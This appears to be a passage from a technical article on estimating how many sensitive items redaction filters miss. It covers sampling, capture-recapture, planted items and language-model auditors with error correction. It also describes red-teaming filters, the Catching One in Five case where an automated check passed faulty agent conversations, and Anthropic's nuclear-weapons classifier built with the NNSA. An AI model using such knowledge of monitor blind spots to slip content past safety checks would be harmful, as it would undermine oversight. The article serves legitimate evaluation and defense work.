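The 3,000 documents read contained 41 leaks. Weighting each leak by the number of documents it represents gives 2,900 leaks in the release, a rate of 0.29%. The weights are needed because two thirds of the sample came from a tenth of the documents. Without them, the rate would be 1.4%, or nearly 14,000 leaks, which is far too high.

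Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the short messages, which seemed safe. One leak in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with about 20 to 5,000 leaks among all 900,000. Reviewers who skipped the short messages would have no estimate for nine tenths of the release.

Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, which makes review software, consider simple random sampling sufficient for most lawsuits. The case for sampling groups separately is stronger in redaction, because a filter's recall can vary so much with language and document type. If 1% of a release is in Turkish, a random sample of 3,000 documents will contain about 30 Turkish ones. Even if all 30 are clean, one in ten of the other Turkish documents could still leak sensitive information.

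### Estimating the total from two filters

Comparing what two filters caught gives an estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population.

Suppose filter A finds 900 sensitive items in a set of documents, filter B finds 800, and 760 items are on both lists. B found 760 of A's 900 items, or 84.4%. If B is equally good at finding the items that A missed, its 800 items are 84.4% of the total:

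total = 900 × 800 ÷ 760 ≈ 947

The two lists together contain 900 + 800 − 760 = 940 different items, so only about seven escaped both filters. This estimate doesn't require labeled documents, although someone should check that the listed items are actually sensitive. If 100 of the items that only A found were harmless, the formula would give a total of 842.

The weak point is the assumption that B does as well on the items A missed as on the items A found. If the documents also contained 200 phone numbers written out in words, and neither filter recognised that form, the counts would still be 900, 800 and 760 and the estimate would still be 947, but the true total would be 1,147. The two filters together would have missed about 207 items instead of seven, and their combined recall would be 82% instead of 99%.

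The estimate can also be too high. If patterns find 500 phone numbers and a name model finds 500 names, and only five items are on both lists, the formula gives a total of 50,000. Estimating each type of item separately avoids this, as long as both filters look for that type. A blind spot that both filters share is harder to fix. The best remedy is a second searcher that works very differently from the first, such as a person who reads a sample of the documents without seeing the filter's masks.

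Duplicate documents allow a cruder comparison. According to PBS, Associated Press reporters found names in the Epstein files that were masked in one copy of a document but readable in another. A publisher can use software to find such pairs before release. Each pair contains either a miss or an unnecessary mask, so a person should review it.

### Planting test items

An operator can estimate how many items a filter misses by planting invented names, numbers and passwords in real documents before filtering them. Suppose the operator plants 2,000 items and the filter removes 1,960, or 98%. If the filter also removed 49,000 real items, there were probably about 49,000 ÷ 0.98 = 50,000 real items in total, so it missed about 1,000.

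Planting sensitive items makes a test more efficient because every planted item tests the filter, whereas many randomly chosen documents contain nothing sensitive. If the filter removes all of 3,000 planted items, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.1% on its miss rate for such items.

Recall measured on planted items applies only to items like them. OpenAI's tests of Privacy Filter suggest that two operators could plant the same 2,000 phone numbers in the same documents and get recalls of 92% and 32%, depending on whether they put a clue in front of each number. Neither figure would apply to names, or to indirect identifiers such as a remark about an island's only vet. To estimate recall on real text, an operator needs to plant items that resemble the real ones in wording and position as well as type, and can't be sure of doing so without knowing what the filter misses.

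An obviously fake item can also spoil the test. If a filter leaves a planted "your-password-here" alone, that counts as a miss, even though filters should ignore placeholders. The operator also has to record where the planted items are and remove any that survive before releasing the documents.

Planted leaks can also test human reviewers. If an operator hides 50 leaks in the documents reviewers will read and the reviewers find 45, they catch roughly 90% of leaks of that kind. The operator can then use that rate to adjust the limit from the rule of three.

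### Language models as auditors

A language model can check every document in a release, which people can't. But an operator who relies on the model needs to know how often it misses a leak and how often it reports one that isn't there.

Jeon and colleagues measured both errors for GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in RedacBench. When given the original texts, which supported all 8,053 facts, it wrongly judged that 1.45% of them could not be inferred, the kind of error that hides a leak. When given texts with the evidence for a fact removed, it wrongly judged that 211 of the facts (2.62%) could still be inferred, which makes a filter look worse than it is.

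Both tests used clear cases, in which the evidence was either all present or all gone, but redacted documents contain many facts that a filter has only partly hidden. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini gave the same masked texts security scores 50 percentage points apart, so at least one of them must have been wrong far more often on those texts than the error rates of 1.45% and 2.62% suggest.

OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to check the labels in PII-Masking-300k. The model reviewed items that the filter had marked but the dataset had not, and classified about 10,000 of them as real personal details that the dataset's makers had overlooked. People checked 100 of these and agreed with every one. By the rule of three, up to about 3% could still be wrong, or 300 of the 10,000.

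GPT-5.4 did worse on the opposite kind of disagreement, where the dataset labelled an item as sensitive and the filter had left it in. When the model judged whether these labels were mistakes, people agreed with it only 85% of the time, so OpenAI didn't use its decisions to correct them. The 85% is more relevant than the 100 out of 100 to someone auditing a release for misses, because the auditor is judging text that the filter left in.

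GPT-5.4 reviewed only disagreements between the dataset and the filter, so the exercise also couldn't find items that both had missed, a limitation it shares with capture-recapture.

The people who checked GPT-5.4's decisions saw each answer before marking whether they agreed with it, which can influence their judgment. In the Redgrave test, the expert's own reading had found 73 relevant documents. The researchers then showed the expert the AI's reasons for disagreeing about 151 documents that the expert had marked as irrelevant. The expert changed ten of these to relevant and six to borderline. Cameron points out that no second expert checked the changes, so nobody knows whether they were corrections or the expert was merely persuaded. If all ten changes to relevant were right, the expert had originally missed at least 12% of the relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that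 reviewers work without knowing the software's answer. An operator could do this by having people label the sample first and then comparing their labels with the model's.

### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

If the auditor's error rates are known, the operator can correct the leak rate it reports. Let t be the share of leaking documents that the auditor flags and c the share of clean documents that it flags by mistake. With a true leak rate of p, the share it flags in total is

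f = t × p + c × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (f − c) ÷ (t − c)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

Suppose an auditor has the error rates of RedacBench's judge, so t is 98.55% and c is 2.62%, and it flags 3,000 of 100,000 documents:

p = (3.00% − 2.62%) ÷ (98.55% − 2.62%) ≈ 0.4%

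About 400 documents leak, not 3,000. The auditor has found roughly 390 of them, and the other 2,610 flags are false alarms.

The corrected figure is much less certain than it looks. With 211 false alarms in 8,053 cases, the true value of c could plausibly be from about 2.3% to 3.0%. That range alone means the number of leaking documents could be anywhere from 30 to 760. Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error shows that when leaks are rare, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from c. Human reviewers should therefore spend most of their labelling time on clean documents, even though the operator is interested in the leaking ones.

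Reading the flagged documents is often better than correcting statistically for false alarms. At the Justice Department's pace, one person could read 3,000 pages in three days and would then have a list of real leaks to fix. If the reader confirmed 390 leaks, dividing by t would give an estimated total of 396. False alarms would no longer affect the result, and the remaining uncertainty would be about the leaks the auditor missed.

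That uncertainty can be large. The correction still works if the labelled sample contains a higher share of leaks than the release, as Lee and colleagues explain, but t and c must be the same in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a GPT-5.4 judge on 164 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers and used the result to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The paper lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. This assumption is especially doubtful for redaction, because the leaks that remain after filtering are the ones that were hard for a model to detect. An auditor that catches 98.55% of all sensitive items might catch only half of those that another language model has missed.

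The correction also becomes unstable as t and c get closer together, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). In the extreme case, the auditor never flags anything, so f, t and c are all zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations found 23 distinct faults.

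The language model behind that check had flagged many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected faults in 125 of a later set of 220 conversations. Most of the notes concerned the customer's order or its confirmation, but the scoring form had no category for such faults, and the model recorded nearly all of them under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. An operator whose auditor reports no leaks should therefore plant a few obvious ones and check that they reach the final report.

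### When somebody is trying to get past the filter

These estimates apply only to documents like those in the sample. Suppose five messages in a million come from an employee smuggling out customer data, and the filter misses all five. The employee has succeeded every time, but the leak rate is 0.0005%, which is too low to rule out even with a sample of 300,000 messages that contains no leaks. If the employee starts only after the test, the sample contains none of these messages.

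Red-team testing covers this case by paying people to act as the writer. They receive harmless stand-ins for the sensitive material, such as an invented customer list, and try to get them through the filter. They should have whatever a real writer would have, including unlimited private attempts if anyone can download the filter. A useful result would be the number of attempts or hours they needed to get something through.

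The rule of three doesn't apply to failed attacks, because they aren't a random sample of everything a writer might try. If a hundred blocked attempts all used look-alike letters, they are no evidence that the filter catches numbers written out in words. A successful attack is more informative, because the operator can generate many variations of it and add them to the filter's regular tests.

The motivated-intruder test measures whether readers can identify the people in redacted documents. Testers with ordinary research skills and a web connection, but no inside knowledge, try to name those people, and the documents' owner checks their guesses against the originals. RAT-Bench is similar but uses a language model as the intruder. The documents in these tests can be a random sample, so the rule of three does apply. If the testers fail on all 100 documents in a sample, they would probably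 succeed on fewer than 3% of the rest. This limit holds only for intruders with the same skill and tools, so a publisher should repeat the test when better search agents appear.

A result also applies only to the version of the filter that was tested. When Zhang and colleagues had people review a later version of the ordering agent, the reviewers found 14 new patterns of failure, including several old faults that had come back after developers fixed them. The automated check again missed them.

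Comparing filter versions after each update takes much less work than a full retest. The operator runs the old and new filters on the same documents and has people read only those where the output differs. If the two versions disagree on 2,000 documents out of a million, any leak that the update introduced must be among those 2,000. The comparison doesn't reveal leaks that both versions share, so the operator still needs a fresh random sample from time to time, which also helps detect changes in the incoming text, such as a new kind of form.

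### Testing on data the tester can't see

The people best able to test a filter often aren't allowed to read the documents it is meant to filter. Ford and colleagues note that researchers outside a patient's clinical team usually can't see identifiable records, which limits who can label them. As a result, developers have built even recent English-language filters for medical text largely on a single public collection. Ochs and Habernal would like to see access to private text, but even when someone gets it, other researchers can't repeat the test.

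One partial solution is for an outside tester to write a program that plants items, runs the filter and counts the misses. The hospital runs the program on its own machines and returns only the counts. Others still have to trust the hospital's staff to label the sample correctly, but they can inspect the method.

Another option is to use invented test data. Anthropic did this when it worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on a classifier to recognise conversations about building nuclear weapons. Neither could show the other its data, because much of what the NNSA knew to look for is classified and Anthropic had to protect the privacy of the users whose conversations it held.

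After a year of testing Claude in a secure environment, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing classified information. Anthropic built a classifier from the list and generated hundreds of harmful and harmless test prompts based on examples from the agency. It ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then improved the classifier and repeated the process.

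In these tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, so nearly three quarters of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and with a sample that small the true false-alarm rate could be as high as almost 4%. Real conversations about nuclear topics are mostly harmless, so a rate anywhere near that limit would produce far more false alarms than real detections.

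The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic ran it on real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's red team. The team's members didn't know the classifier was running, so this was a fairer test than one they had prepared for.

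Anthropic could find the false alarms by examining the conversations the classifier had flagged. To estimate how many harmful conversations it missed, someone with permission to see both the users' messages and the classified information would have to read a sample of those it let through.
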